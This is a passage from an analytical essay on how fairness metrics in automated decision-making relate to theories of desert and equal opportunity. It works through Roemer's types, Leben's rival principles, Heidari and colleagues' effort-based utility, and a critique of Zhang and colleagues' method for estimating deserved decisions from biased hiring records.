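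Common tests of fairness may also fit some principles of justice better than others. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) compare these tests with desert, strict equality, sufficiency and priority. Sufficiency requires that everyone have enough. Priority means that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Suppose two people can have either 1 and 10 units of some good, or 1 unit each. Strict equality favours 1 unit each, although this makes one person worse off and nobody better off, while priority favours 1 and 10.

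Kuppler and colleagues conclude that metrics of equal opportunity apply only when an institution allocates by deservingness, and fail when it should aim at equality, sufficiency or priority. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with similar experience register as unemployed. Because employers discriminate, 30 of the men and 50 of the women will still be out of work in six months. An employment office has 80 training places and wants to give them to the people who need them. If it has to select men and women at equal rates, it will train 40 of each, so at least ten places will go to men who would have found work anyway, and at least ten women who need help will miss out.

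The detailed analysis is more qualified than the summary. Selecting equal shares of each group treats sex as a matter of luck that should make no difference. This is a reasonable safeguard if people deserve things only for what they are responsible for, but it doesn't measure whether anyone gets what they deserve. The paper concludes that the existing metrics of this kind don't capture desert either. It adds that these women might deserve more help because they aren't responsible for the discrimination, in which case equal rates would be wrong on grounds of desert too.

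Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, spell out the assumptions about desert behind two fairness metrics. A firm that imposes statistical parity implicitly assumes that the groups are equally deserving on average. If it imposes equalised odds, it assumes this only among people with the same true outcome. They add that people's claims depend on whether a decision would benefit them. An interview benefits any qualified applicant, but a loan can harm someone who will default.

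### One classifier, several principles

Rawls does not extend his argument to punishment. He thinks criminal law exists to stop people from injuring each other, so in a just society it will normally punish only people who have done wrong. Unequal pay, in his view, exists to cover the cost of training and attract people to useful jobs. So someone could reject desert in hiring and still want it in a criminal court. Parole is a useful test because it involves both punishment and public safety.

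*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) applies rival principles to a hypothetical model that labels 600 White and 200 Black prisoners as high or low risk.

| Label | White, reoffend | White, don't reoffend | Black, reoffend | Black, don't reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 270 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Low risk | 20 | 280 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who judges the model by its intended results may find it fair. It labels half of each group high risk, and 90% of those labels are correct in both groups. The low-risk labels look much less fair, since 93% are correct for White prisoners and 50% for Black prisoners.

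A principle of compensation concerns the people whom the model harms. Among prisoners who would not reoffend, the model wrongly labels 10% of White prisoners and 17% of Black prisoners as high risk, so under this principle it is unfair to Black prisoners.

Leben's libertarian principle treats a group's rate of reoffending as its "contribution", which has little to do with Nozick's history of fair transfers. A model violates the principle only if its error rates differ between groups by more than their reoffending rates do. The reoffending rates are 48% and 70%, a gap of 22 percentage points. The model misses 7% of White reoffenders and 36% of Black ones, a gap of 29 points, so it violates the principle.

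Under the desert principle, the model should treat people alike if they are alike in what results from their own efforts. Leben suggests that prior convictions might count but parents' education should not, even if it predicts reoffending extremely well, so the model would already have to aim at something other than the most accurate forecast. A desertist might also judge a prisoner from a privileged background more harshly than a poor one with the same three convictions, but the table contains no such information. Leben's broadest version of the principle compares only people who do reoffend. Among them, the model labels 93% of White prisoners and 64% of Black prisoners high risk, so on this measure White prisoners have grounds to complain.

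A utilitarian wants the largest total benefit, so they need a value for each outcome. Leben assigns 300 to detaining someone who would reoffend, −200 to detaining someone who wouldn't, −300 to releasing someone who reoffends, and 100 to releasing someone who doesn't. With these values, detention is the better choice whenever the chance of reoffending exceeds one in three. Leben then multiplies the values for Black prisoners who would not reoffend by 1.4, to reflect the social cost of imprisoning them, which raises the threshold for detaining Black prisoners to about 41%. He expects such weights to make the groups' results more equal. But half of the Black prisoners with low-risk labels reoffend, so a utilitarian who knew only the labels would still detain every Black prisoner in the example unless the weight exceeded 2.

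Leben's prioritarian tries to make the worst result as good as possible. With the unweighted values, the worst result is releasing someone who reoffends, which is a reason to detain more people. If only the prisoners' welfare counts, the worst result is detaining someone who would not have reoffended, which is a reason to detain fewer.

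## Whether effort, ability and luck can be told apart

Leben's desert principle and Zhang and colleagues' phrase "actions, efforts, or abilities" both assume that someone can separate what people did from what merely happened to them. They also assume that the different things people did support the same decision.

### Three applicants for one interview

A person can deserve something for their actions, efforts or abilities, and these three grounds often favour different people. Suppose a firm can interview only one of these applicants for a bookkeeping job.

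| | Hours of study | Skills test | Record at last job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 900 | 61% | Kept accurate books for a corner shop |
| Karim | 200 | 88% | None yet |
| Ewa | 400 | 74% | Recovered £40,000 of unpaid invoices |

Ruth deserves the interview most if effort is what counts, Karim if it is ability, and Ewa if it is what someone has done. The firm could combine the three, but it would first have to decide how many hours of study are worth one point on the test.

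Zhang and colleagues let whoever applies their method decide what makes someone deserving. In their example of a bank loan, a pre-set rule turns an applicant's income, debts and late payments into a score, and the applicant counts as deserving the loan if the score is high enough. The rule gives a high income the same weight whether it comes from hard work, talent or family connections.

Aristotle thought that the thing being given out determines which quality matters. The best flutes should go to the best players, not to the players from the best families. By that reasoning Karim should get the interview, since the job requires bookkeeping skill, and Ruth should get a prize for perseverance if there is one. This reasoning works less well for pay, because meritocrats still disagree about whether a just wage reflects skill, effort or contribution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of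 Philosophy's entry on meritocracy.

### The responsibility principle and the natural lottery

Karim's claim looks weaker if he learns quickly because of his genes. Many philosophers hold that people can deserve something only on the basis of what they are responsible for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert calls this the Responsibility Principle and lists Wojciech Sadurski as one of its defenders. Zhang and colleagues cite Sadurski as a source for their idea of desert, but they count abilities regardless of how people came to have them.

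In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls compares the distribution of talent at birth to a lottery. Nobody deserves to be born gifted, any more than they deserve to be born rich. So anyone who objects when family wealth decides who gets ahead has the same reason to object when talent decides. Rawls thinks the same doubt applies to effort, because people's willingness to try also depends on their families and social circumstances.

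This threatens to start a regress:

1. Ruth deserves the interview for her effort only if she is responsible for making it.
2. She made it because she is persistent, so she must also be responsible for being persistent.
3. She is persistent largely because her parents taught her to be, and she isn't responsible for that.
4. So she doesn't deserve the interview.

The same argument would defeat any other claim about what someone deserves. In a 1995 essay in Boston Review, the economist John Roemer describes a "tree of causes" that leads back from each thing a person does to genes and upbringing. If people never have a real alternative, he says, it becomes appealing to make everyone's life equally successful. A model trained to predict what people deserve would then have no basis for distinguishing between applicants.

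### Replies to the regress

Fred Feldman argues against the responsibility principle. When a restaurant serves spoiled food, the customers who fall ill deserve compensation, though they aren't responsible for being harmed. Similarly, someone who has been grossly insulted deserves an apology, and a sick child deserves her parents' care.

These cases refute the principle as a general rule, but they don't help Karim much. The customers' innocence strengthens their claim, since they would deserve less if they had knowingly eaten bad fish. An interview isn't compensation for anything, so a critic could limit the principle to rewards, prizes and jobs. To let inborn talent count, a defender of desert needs a further premise, such as Miller's view that it is enough for people to have intended what they did.

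Alan Zaitchik's "On Deserving to Deserve" (1977) discusses a version of the regress in which people must deserve whatever makes them deserving. This demand would mean that nobody deserves anything, because each basis for desert would need a further deserved basis. Zaitchik thinks we should reject the demand because we are much surer that some people deserve some things than we are that the demand is correct. This is reasonable, but it won't persuade someone who already doubts that anyone deserves anything. It also doesn't settle whether the firm should count talent.

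George Sher points out that nobody did anything to deserve being born or having air to breathe, yet this undermines no one's claim to a prize, because everybody has these things. An undeserved advantage can undermine a claim only if others lack it and could not have made up for it. Karim's quickness doesn't cancel his claim if Ruth could have matched his score by studying harder, but it might if no amount of study would have been enough.

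Sher also thinks that people differ less in their capacity to make an effort than in how much they use that capacity. This empirical claim is hard to test because records cover what people did, not what they could have done.

### Comparing effort within types

Roemer's proposal gets around this difficulty by looking at what other people in the same circumstances did. Roemer (2002) writes a person's result as

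u(C, e, φ),

where C stands for circumstances, e for effort and φ for the policy in force. The result could be income, life expectancy or anything else for which a society wants to equalise opportunity. Everyone with the same circumstances belongs to the same type, and Roemer measures people's effort by their rank within their type.

In the *Boston Review* essay, Roemer applies this to smoking. Suppose the median 60-year-old White female professor has smoked for 8 years and the median 60-year-old Black male steelworker for 30. He considers the two equally responsible, because half the people of each type smoked less. If the public pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should pay for the steelworker's too. He reasons that nobody chooses their type, so nobody is responsible for how much its members tend to smoke. If every steelworker had smoked for 30 years, none of them would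 have had a real option not to smoke.

Roemer does not deny that the steelworker chose to smoke. He thinks people can be responsible for a choice without having to bear all its consequences, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 154* explains.

The method can reverse a ranking based on raw effort. Suppose these are the weekly study hours at three points in each of two types.

| Type | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
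|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Advantaged | 6 | 10 | 13 |

Dana, who belongs to the disadvantaged type, studies for 6 hours, longer than 80% of her type. Will, who belongs to the advantaged type, studies for 10 hours, longer than 50% of his. Roemer would therefore say that Dana makes the greater effort. An ideal policy would give her the same prospects as an advantaged student at the same rank, who studies for 13 hours. In practice no policy can achieve this at every rank, so Roemer looks for the one that brings the types' results closest together.

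Will may still know more mathematics than Dana. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer says that his theory is about fairness to the people competing for a position and neglects the people whom the winners will serve. He thinks both matter. So a university could use his method to compare efforts, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give effort relative to ability.

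The ranking also assumes that all differences between people within a type come from effort. Roemer accepts that some will come from luck or unmeasured circumstances, and he would reduce the error by measuring more circumstances. Five circumstances (sex, race, rural or urban background, and four levels each of IQ and parental income) produce 128 types, or roughly 8,000 people per type in a population of about a million. Sweden's records allow more than a thousand types. But there is a limit, because twenty yes-or-no circumstances would divide a million people into about a million types, and someone who is alone in a type can't be ranked.

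### Who writes the list of circumstances

Adding a single circumstance can change who comes out ahead. Of every 100 students in Dana's type, 80 study for less than 6 hours. Suppose that 70 of the 100 look after younger siblings, and that 68 of those 70 study for less than 6 hours, as do 12 of the other 30. Nobody in Will's type has such duties. If an analyst adds caring for siblings to the list, Dana's type splits in two:

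- If Dana looks after siblings, she moves up to the 97th percentile of her new type.
- If she doesn't, she drops to the 40th and now ranks below Will.

Neither student has studied a minute more or less.

The records can show that students who look after siblings study less, but not whether caring for siblings excuses them. A fondness for video games might predict hours of study just as well, but few people would call it a circumstance. Economists often measure inequality of opportunity by how well circumstances predict outcomes, and *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (2026) uses machine learning to improve such estimates. If analysts counted every good predictor as a circumstance, they would, as in the regress, attribute less and less to effort as their models improved.

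Roemer resists this. When a collaborator suggested treating brain scans as a circumstance, Roemer strongly opposed it, because every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it. Finding the brain state therefore doesn't excuse anybody. Roemer is a compatibilist: he thinks people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have physical causes. He generally holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought. This stops the regress, but it is a philosophical position that data can't confirm.

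Roemer's own lists of circumstances are controversial. For education, he suggests counting natural intelligence as a circumstance, which would remove much of ability from "actions, efforts, or abilities". Meritocrats agree that equal opportunity should cancel the advantage of rich parents, but they disagree about inborn advantages. Roemer also argues that children below some age of consent aren't responsible for what they do, so everything a person did before, say, 16 counts as a circumstance. On this view, if Dana and Will are 15, their hours of study have no bearing on what they deserve. A university that chose among 17-year-olds on this basis would have to disregard most of their school records. Roemer acknowledges that the view has radical implications, and recommends better early education instead of a lower age of consent.

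The list can also change as science advances. Roemer notes that if doctors could measure people's inborn susceptibility to nicotine, it should become part of their type, and some smoking would no longer look like a free choice.

He leaves the list to society, which is more honest than pretending that statisticians can discover it. Kuppler and colleagues, however, mention the worry that a state would be paternalistic if it enforced a controversial view of desert. Society would also have to decide how much unequal opportunity matters. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) divides people into types by observable circumstances and uses a single number to represent how strongly a planner objects to differences between them.

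### Effort-based utility

In 2018, Heidari, Loi and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, applied these ideas to machine learning. They divide a person's features into those for which it is acceptable to hold the person accountable, such as job experience, and those for which it isn't, such as race. A person's effort-based utility, d, is the benefit they should get on the basis of the first kind alone. "Effort" here covers everything for which people are accountable, which may include talent. The actual utility, a, is the benefit they get from the model's decision. The difference is their advantage:

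u = a − d.

If an employee's experience justifies a salary worth 0.6 on some scale and the model assigns one worth 0.5, her advantage is −0.1.

Heidari and colleagues then define two kinds of equal opportunity. The Rawlsian kind requires people with the same d to have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their race or background. Rawls lets talent count in competitions for jobs, although he denies that anyone deserves their talents. The luck-egalitarian kind, which follows Roemer, requires the same chances for people who have the same rank of d within their group. If hours of study stood for d, the Rawlsian kind would compare Dana with advantaged students who study for 6 hours, and the luck-egalitarian kind would compare her with those who study for 13.

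The table uses these definitions to show exactly what familiar fairness criteria assume about what people deserve and receive. Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction.

| Criterion | Deserved (d) | Received (a) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
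| Predictive value parity | Ŷ | Y | Luck-egalitarian |

If repayment shows who deserves a loan, someone who would repay has an advantage of −1 if refused and 0 if approved. Giving such people the same chances of −1 and 0 in each group means approving them at equal rates, which is half of the equalised odds criterion. The same reasoning for people who would default gives the other half. But the assumption about repayment can easily be false, for instance when discrimination at work causes some borrowers to default.

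Equal accuracy has a more obvious flaw, because it makes no distinction between paying someone too much and paying them too little.

Predictive value parity requires a given prediction to be right equally often in each group. Heidari and colleagues use drunk driving to explain how people could deserve what a model predicts for them. The law punishes equally risky drivers alike, although only a few of them crash, because luck largely determines which ones do. A model generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive value parity. On their account, this matters less than it seems, because the two rest on different views of what people deserve, and usually at most one of those views is right for a given decision.

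*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still credits Heidari and colleagues with the moral basis for metrics of equal opportunity. But these metrics have the same weakness as the test that compared the clinic's two districts, since a bank could satisfy equalised odds by refusing every applicant.

Heidari and colleagues also propose choosing the model that gives the worst-off group the highest average utility, within a limit on prediction error. When they tested this on crime predictions for 1,994 American communities, a method that equalised errors between groups left the disadvantaged group much worse off. They invented the utility formulas for this test, so it shows only that the wrong criterion could do serious harm.

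Some approaches leave the division of features to experts and the people affected. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) instead proposes estimating this division from participants' answers.

### Recent measures of effort

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, try to measure effort that people have already made. They begin with two applicants who have identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder for hers. By analogy with force in physics, which is mass times acceleration, they define effort as disadvantage times improvement:

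E = m × σ(A).

In the study of American households, A is the average yearly change in income, in units of $10,000, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The multiplier m should reflect childhood poverty, but the data don't include that, so the study uses the poverty rate for each person's race, divided by the highest rate. This makes m 1 for Black people and 0.33 for White people.

The formula can give a household whose income falls a higher effort score than one whose income rises. A White household whose income rises by $10,000 every year scores 0.33 × 0.73, or 0.24, while a Black household whose income falls by $10,000 every year scores 1 × 0.27, or 0.27. Nguyen and colleagues call race an imperfect proxy, but the problem would remain with perfect data on poverty, because multiplying by m can reward disadvantage even where there is no improvement. They tested the formula's measure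 of improvement over time in an experiment with 149 people, but did not test the multiplier.

Other researchers use "effort" to mean what a rejected applicant would still have to do to get approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures this as the smallest set of changes that would be enough. If one applicant needs $200 more income and a comparable one needs $400, the second faces twice the burden. In mortgage data, rejected women faced a larger burden than rejected men even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Adding a penalty during training reduced the gap by more than half, with only modest changes to the model's predictions.

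This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure desert. Nguyen and colleagues object that this kind of effort changes whenever the lender changes its model, whereas the effort a person has made depends only on that person's history. This kind of effort is also undefined for anyone the lender approves.

*A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (Lee, 2025) avoids choosing between students like Dana and students like Will. Universities would fill their regular places on raw merit alone, then add places for applicants whose merit exceeds the threshold after a correction for socioeconomic status. In Lee's results, the additional students all came from the poorer half of the distribution and made up less than 0.15% of the cohort. A university can sometimes add places, but the firm with one interview still has to choose between Ruth, Karim and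 Ewa.

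## Whether the estimated quantity is desert

To choose between Ruth, Karim and Ewa, the firm has to decide how much effort, ability and past achievement should count. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose takes the answer from recruiters' past choices. Given enough old files, it estimates each applicant's probability of deserving an interview, and nobody has to say what makes an applicant deserving. If the recruiters invited applicants with high test scores and ignored hours of study, the method will rank Karim above Ruth, whether or not he deserves the interview more.

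### What the assumptions leave out

The method assumes that race makes no difference to what equally qualified people deserve, that unfairness goes in only one direction, and that the auxiliary variable Z predicts desert without affecting the bias. None of these assumptions refers to effort, action or ability. As Zhang and colleagues concede, a coin toss would satisfy the assumption about race. The assumption about Z excludes coin tosses, because nothing in an application predicts how a coin will land, but it allows rules that are nearly as silly.

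Suppose a firm's recruiters like cream paper. If they ignored race, they would call 60% of applicants who use cream paper and 30% of those who use plain paper. In fact, they reject 40% of the Black applicants they would otherwise have called and call 20% of the White applicants they would otherwise have rejected. With paper colour as Z, these numbers match those in the invented example that explained the formula, so the formula again gives the answer that 60% of applicants with cream paper and 30% of the others deserve a call.

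Zhang and colleagues could reply that paper colour doesn't belong in V, which should contain only characteristics relevant to the decision. An analyst can use a theory of desert to choose those characteristics, and might restrict V to evidence of skill and preparation. But the recruiters' choices would still determine how much each item counts. The admissions study by Islev and colleagues has the same limit. They chose their criteria after reading the programme's guidelines, watching staff evaluate applications and taking part in committee discussions, but the weights still came from the committee's scores.

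Leaving things out of V is also risky. When Islev and colleagues trained a model on the committee's original scores, with no bias added, it rated the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version, on a scale from 4 to 20. They suggest that the model's summaries of the documents left out some relevant qualities related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. The difference almost vanished when they gave a model fuller information. Similarly, if V omits a qualification more common in one group, people who look equally qualified may not be equally deserving, and the assumption about race fails.

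### Three readings of the desert decision

Zhang and colleagues describe Y* in three ways, which can give three different decisions. They say it is what people deserve for their actions, efforts or abilities. They also call it "the decision that would have been made in the absence of unfairness". In their loan example, it is whatever the bank's pre-set scoring rule would produce.

Suppose a bank's written rule requires an income of £30,000, but its officers waive the rule for long-standing customers of any race. Irene earns £28,000, has banked there for twenty years and has repaid every debt early. Hugo gets £50,000 a year from a family trust, and his relatives have always paid his bills.

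| | Officers' decision without racial bias | Bank's written rule | Deserved for own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | Yes | No |

The written rule grants an entitlement, like the blonde runner's medal. The rule in the loan example also uses only characteristics associated with default, so following it is closer to forecasting repayment than to judging what anyone has done.

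The loan example has another odd feature. Zhang and colleagues write the applicant's score as

U* = g(V, ε*),

where g is the bank's rule and ε* is an independent error term, and the applicant deserves the loan if U* is above zero. Two people with identical files can therefore deserve different decisions. This makes sense if ε* stands for relevant facts that the file omits. If it is pure chance, it is hard to see how it could affect what anyone deserves.

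The method learns from the officers' decisions, so at best it recovers what they would have decided without racial bias. That matches the written rule only if the officers otherwise follow the rule, and it matches what people deserve only if they otherwise reward the right things. The court ruling that Zhang and colleagues quote to support their assumption about race also fits this narrower reading of what the method estimates, because an employer who rejected everyone born in March, whatever their race, would pass the ruling's test.

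### Mistakes that affect every group

A simple test of the method is whether it detects a mistake that recruiters make about everybody. Zhang and colleagues don't work through such a case, but it can be worked out from their formulas.

Suppose 60% of applicants with ordinary résumés (Z = 0) and 80% of those with good ones (Z = 1) deserve a call. Recruiters overlook a quarter of the deserving applicants of every race, perhaps because they skim. They then discriminate as before, rejecting 40% of the Black applicants they recognise as deserving (α = 0.4) and calling 20% of the White applicants they don't (β = 0.2).

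| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who deserve a call | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Applicants whom recruiters recognise as deserving | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Black applicants called | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| White applicants called | 0.56 | 0.68 |

An analyst who has only the last two rows will find nothing wrong, because the records pass every check that Zhang and colleagues derive from their assumptions. Recruiters call White applicants more often than Black applicants at both levels of résumé quality, and better résumés raise both callback rates. The denominator of the formula is 0.36 × 0.44 − 0.27 × 0.32 = 0.072, so the estimates are 0.27 × 0.12 / 0.072 = 0.45 and 0.36 × 0.12 / 0.072 = 0.60. These are the shares of applicants whom the recruiters recognised as deserving, and they still include all of the mistake the recruiters made about everybody.

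If recruiters overlook a share m of deserving people in every group, the callback rates depend on τz only through (1 − m)τz, so more data could not distinguish this case from one in which fewer people were deserving. The assumption of one-way unfairness rules this case out by stipulation, since under it recruiters never reject a deserving White applicant. In the example, they reject 20% of deserving White applicants, because they overlook a quarter of them but still call a fifth of that quarter through preferential treatment.

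The mistake has a large effect on the degree of unfairness, θ. If half the applicants are White, half have good résumés, and race and quality are independent, the method would estimate that about 15% of applicants got a decision they did not deserve, when the true figure is 29%.

If recruiters overlook the same share of every kind of deserving applicant, the ranking doesn't change, because 0.45 and 0.60 are in the same order as 0.60 and 0.80. But recruiters may well overlook some kinds more than others. Suppose they undervalue evening courses like the one Nadia took. Among applicants with good résumés, 60% of those who studied in the evening and 50% of university graduates deserve a call, but recruiters overlook half of the deserving evening students, whatever their race, and none of the deserving graduates. The method then estimates 30% for the evening students and 50% for the graduates,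 so it ranks Nadia below applicants who are less likely to deserve a call.

### White applicants as the standard

The résumé experiment gives a clearer view of what plays the part of desert. Zhang and colleagues find β close to zero for almost everyone. If β is exactly zero, the equation for White applicants becomes

μ1z = τz.

The probability of deserving a call is then the rate at which employers called applicants with White names. The degree of unfairness was almost exactly half the raw callback gap, so it is half the amount by which Black applicants fell short of that rate.

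Employers' treatment of White applicants is a questionable standard of desert. In its summary of the study, the research centre J-PAL reports that White applicants from richer, more educated or whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks, and that Black applicants gained no more from a good address than White applicants did. If an analyst added neighbourhood to X, the estimated probability of deserving a call would rise with the wealth of the applicant's neighbours. Zhang and colleagues leave out neighbourhood but include the city where the job is, so by their estimate the same résumé can deserve a call more in Boston than in Chicago. This is reasonable if deserving a call means beating the local competition, but it is harder to reconcile with a definition based on a person's own actions, efforts or abilities.

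The standard also depends on how many people employers had time to interview. Suppose that 30% of the résumés were good enough to deserve an interview in the ordinary sense, and that employers called only applicants from this group. They called 9.65% of the White-named applicants, so they passed over about two-thirds of the deserving White-named applicants. About 22% of all applicants would then have received a decision they did not deserve, compared with the 1.6% that Zhang and colleagues report.

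Other research on biased labels often uses a similar standard. *ProbLog4Fairness* lets users assume that recorded labels are always correct for the group that doesn't face discrimination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) simulates label bias by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, and finds that this affects fairness considerably more than having too few members of the group in the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that outline objects in pictures, defines label bias as systematic error that differs between groups. By that definition, recruiters who overlook a quarter of the deserving applicants in every group add no label bias.

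Researchers who study discrimination have good reason to define bias this way, because discrimination is a difference in treatment. That reason doesn't apply to someone who cares about desert, because a White applicant whom recruiters overlook also fails to get what she deserves.

### Constructs and measurements

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the social scientists' methods to computer science. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers operationalise it when they choose something observable, such as income, to stand for it. Construct validity is how well the resulting numbers capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and say researchers have to support claims about it with several kinds of evidence.

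Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had drawn a similar distinction in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate the construct space, which contains the qualities that ought to determine a decision, from the observed space, which contains what the decision-maker can measure. A college may care about grit, for instance, but see only a survey score for it. Since nobody can inspect the construct space, people have to make assumptions about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are nearly accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter.

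Zhang and colleagues trust the recorded qualifications but distrust the recorded decisions. They also need a weaker assumption of equality, that groups are equally deserving among people with the same qualifications. But their method, like Friedler and colleagues' definition of structural bias, misses distortion that affects all groups alike. That definition compares how much the measurements distort differences between groups with how much they distort differences within them, and Friedler and colleagues say they want it to capture relative distortion, not a change of scale.

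The kinds of evidence Jacobs and Wallach describe would be hard to supply for a measure of desert. One is agreement with already validated measures, and none exists for desert. Another is content validity, which requires researchers to say which understanding of a disputed construct they are measuring and to include everything relevant to it and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach criticise an earlier fairness method for assuming that applicants have a "true quality" that can be accurately measured, when people disagree about what quality is. This criticism would also apply to measuring desert, because people disagree at least as much about what desert is.

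Reliability would be easier to check. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much, so the score was probably a poor measure of it. An analyst could run a similar check on the desert decision by estimating τ separately from the records of two employers who hire for the same job. If the estimates for the same résumé are 0.3 and 0.6, at least one is a poor guide to what the applicant deserves apart from any institution's rules. Both estimates could still be correct about what each employer would do without racial bias. Zhang and colleagues use one real dataset and don't make this comparison.

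*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every human label as a mixture of the property researchers are interested in and the labeler's circumstances. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for cases where the real target is unobservable. The user names some acceptable stand-ins for the target and something the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test then compares how well the model's scores predict each.

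Coston tried this on a model that predicts first-year law school grades from a student's admission test score and undergraduate grades. Although race was not an input, the model predicted whether a student was White with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam. It passed the test for gender but failed the one for race. It failed partly because 93% of students in the data are White, so guessing "White" every time would predict race with little error. But such guesses don't raise AUC, so the model's scores do seem to track race more closely than success.

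The desert decision rule doesn't use race either, but this result suggests that it could still track race closely. Passing the test would be some evidence that it doesn't, but not that it measures desert, because the test covers only one aspect of validity, as Coston emphasises. For example, a rule based on whether applicants used cream paper would pass if applicants of all races used the same stationery.

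### Qualifications that injustice has already shaped

The assumption about race concerns people with the same qualifications, so it leaves out any injustice in how they got those qualifications. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black school-leavers in a town are equally able and hard-working. Only one school teaches bookkeeping, and its pupils are mostly White, so 40 of the White school-leavers and 10 of the Black ones have a certificate. All 200 apply to a firm that calls 60% of applicants with a certificate and 20% of those without, regardless of race, so it calls 36 White and 24 Black applicants. If the firm's standard defines the desert decision, θ is zero despite this gap.

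*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a proposal by the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas to separate direct from systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people with the same files differently. Systemic discrimination arises earlier in people's lives or in other institutions and affects what is in their files. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies this distinction to American earnings. It estimates that discrimination costs Black workers $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct and the rest, about two-fifths, is systemic. If V contained workers' education and job history, the desert method would aim to correct only the direct part.

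This problem isn't visible in the résumé experiment, because its applicants were fictitious and no school or earlier employer had mistreated them. Records about real people can reflect such mistreatment.

According to Barocas and colleagues, a "middle view" of equal opportunity requires decision-makers to discount differences that come from past injustice. To estimate how people would have done with fair opportunities, a decision-maker may need to consider race, because race helps explain what opportunities they had. This conflicts with the assumption that race is irrelevant once qualifications are known. Barocas and colleagues also point out that the view has awkward consequences. Taken to its conclusion, it could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it but could have in a fairer world.

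Changing V sometimes avoids the conflict. Texas guarantees places at its state universities to students in the top 10% of their high-school class. This rule compares students with people who had similar schooling and doesn't mention race. An analyst could likewise use class rank instead of grades. Otherwise the institution can set κ, the amount of extra support, but it must base that number on its own view of justice.

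In *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks object more broadly to aiming at an ideal state computed from old data. They think people should judge the whole course of change a system sets off. In the bookkeeping town, for example, a firm that trained some applicants who lacked certificates might do more for the next group of school-leavers than one that kept θ at zero.

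### The defence

Zhang and colleagues anticipate that some readers will find the desert decision "metaphysical or unverifiable". They reply that the idea deepens our understanding of fairness and leads to useful methods. The second point is stronger, because the improvement these methods bring is worth making whatever their target is called. In the example where recruiters overlook a quarter of deserving applicants, a firm that adopted the estimated rule would raise the chance of a call for Black applicants with ordinary résumés from 27% to 45%. They would still get fewer calls than they deserve, but the firm would have removed the part of the shortfall due to race.

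The method also makes it possible to state what one is assuming and to change it. Zhang and colleagues let an analyst specify δ1, the rate at which recruiters reject deserving White applicants. The corrected formula, with no undeserving Black applicants called, is

τz = μ0z(μ11 − μ10) / [μ01(1 − μ10) − μ00(1 − μ11) − δ1(μ01 − μ00)].

Applied to the same four callback rates, it gives these results.

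| δ1 | Deserve a call, Z = 0 | Deserve a call, Z = 1 | Wrong decisions (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 40% |

The row for 0.2 contains the true rates, so an analyst who knew how often recruiters reject deserving White applicants could correct the mistake completely. A model that only predicts callbacks gives no comparable way to find out how much its results depend on the recruiters being right. But all four rows fit the records perfectly. The records exclude only values above 0.32, which would make the deserved rate for good résumés greater than 1. To choose among the remaining values, someone has to judge independently which White applicants deserved a call.

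Zhang and colleagues report that their results on the résumé data change little under mild or moderate departures from the assumptions but can change substantially under severe ones. Whether a departure is severe depends on what "deserve" means. δ1 may be small if it means being among the few people an unbiased employer would have called, but it is about 0.68 if 30% of applicants deserved an interview.

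So the method more plausibly estimates what recruiters would do without racial bias than what applicants deserve. The name matters because people act on it. Jacobs and Wallach warn that when developers label a system "fair", others may adopt it without checking, and "deserved" could easily have the same effect. A firm that described τ as a callback rate corrected for racial bias could use it in the same way, and would have no reason to tell rejected applicants that they hadn't deserved an interview.

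## Whether a forecast can show what someone deserves

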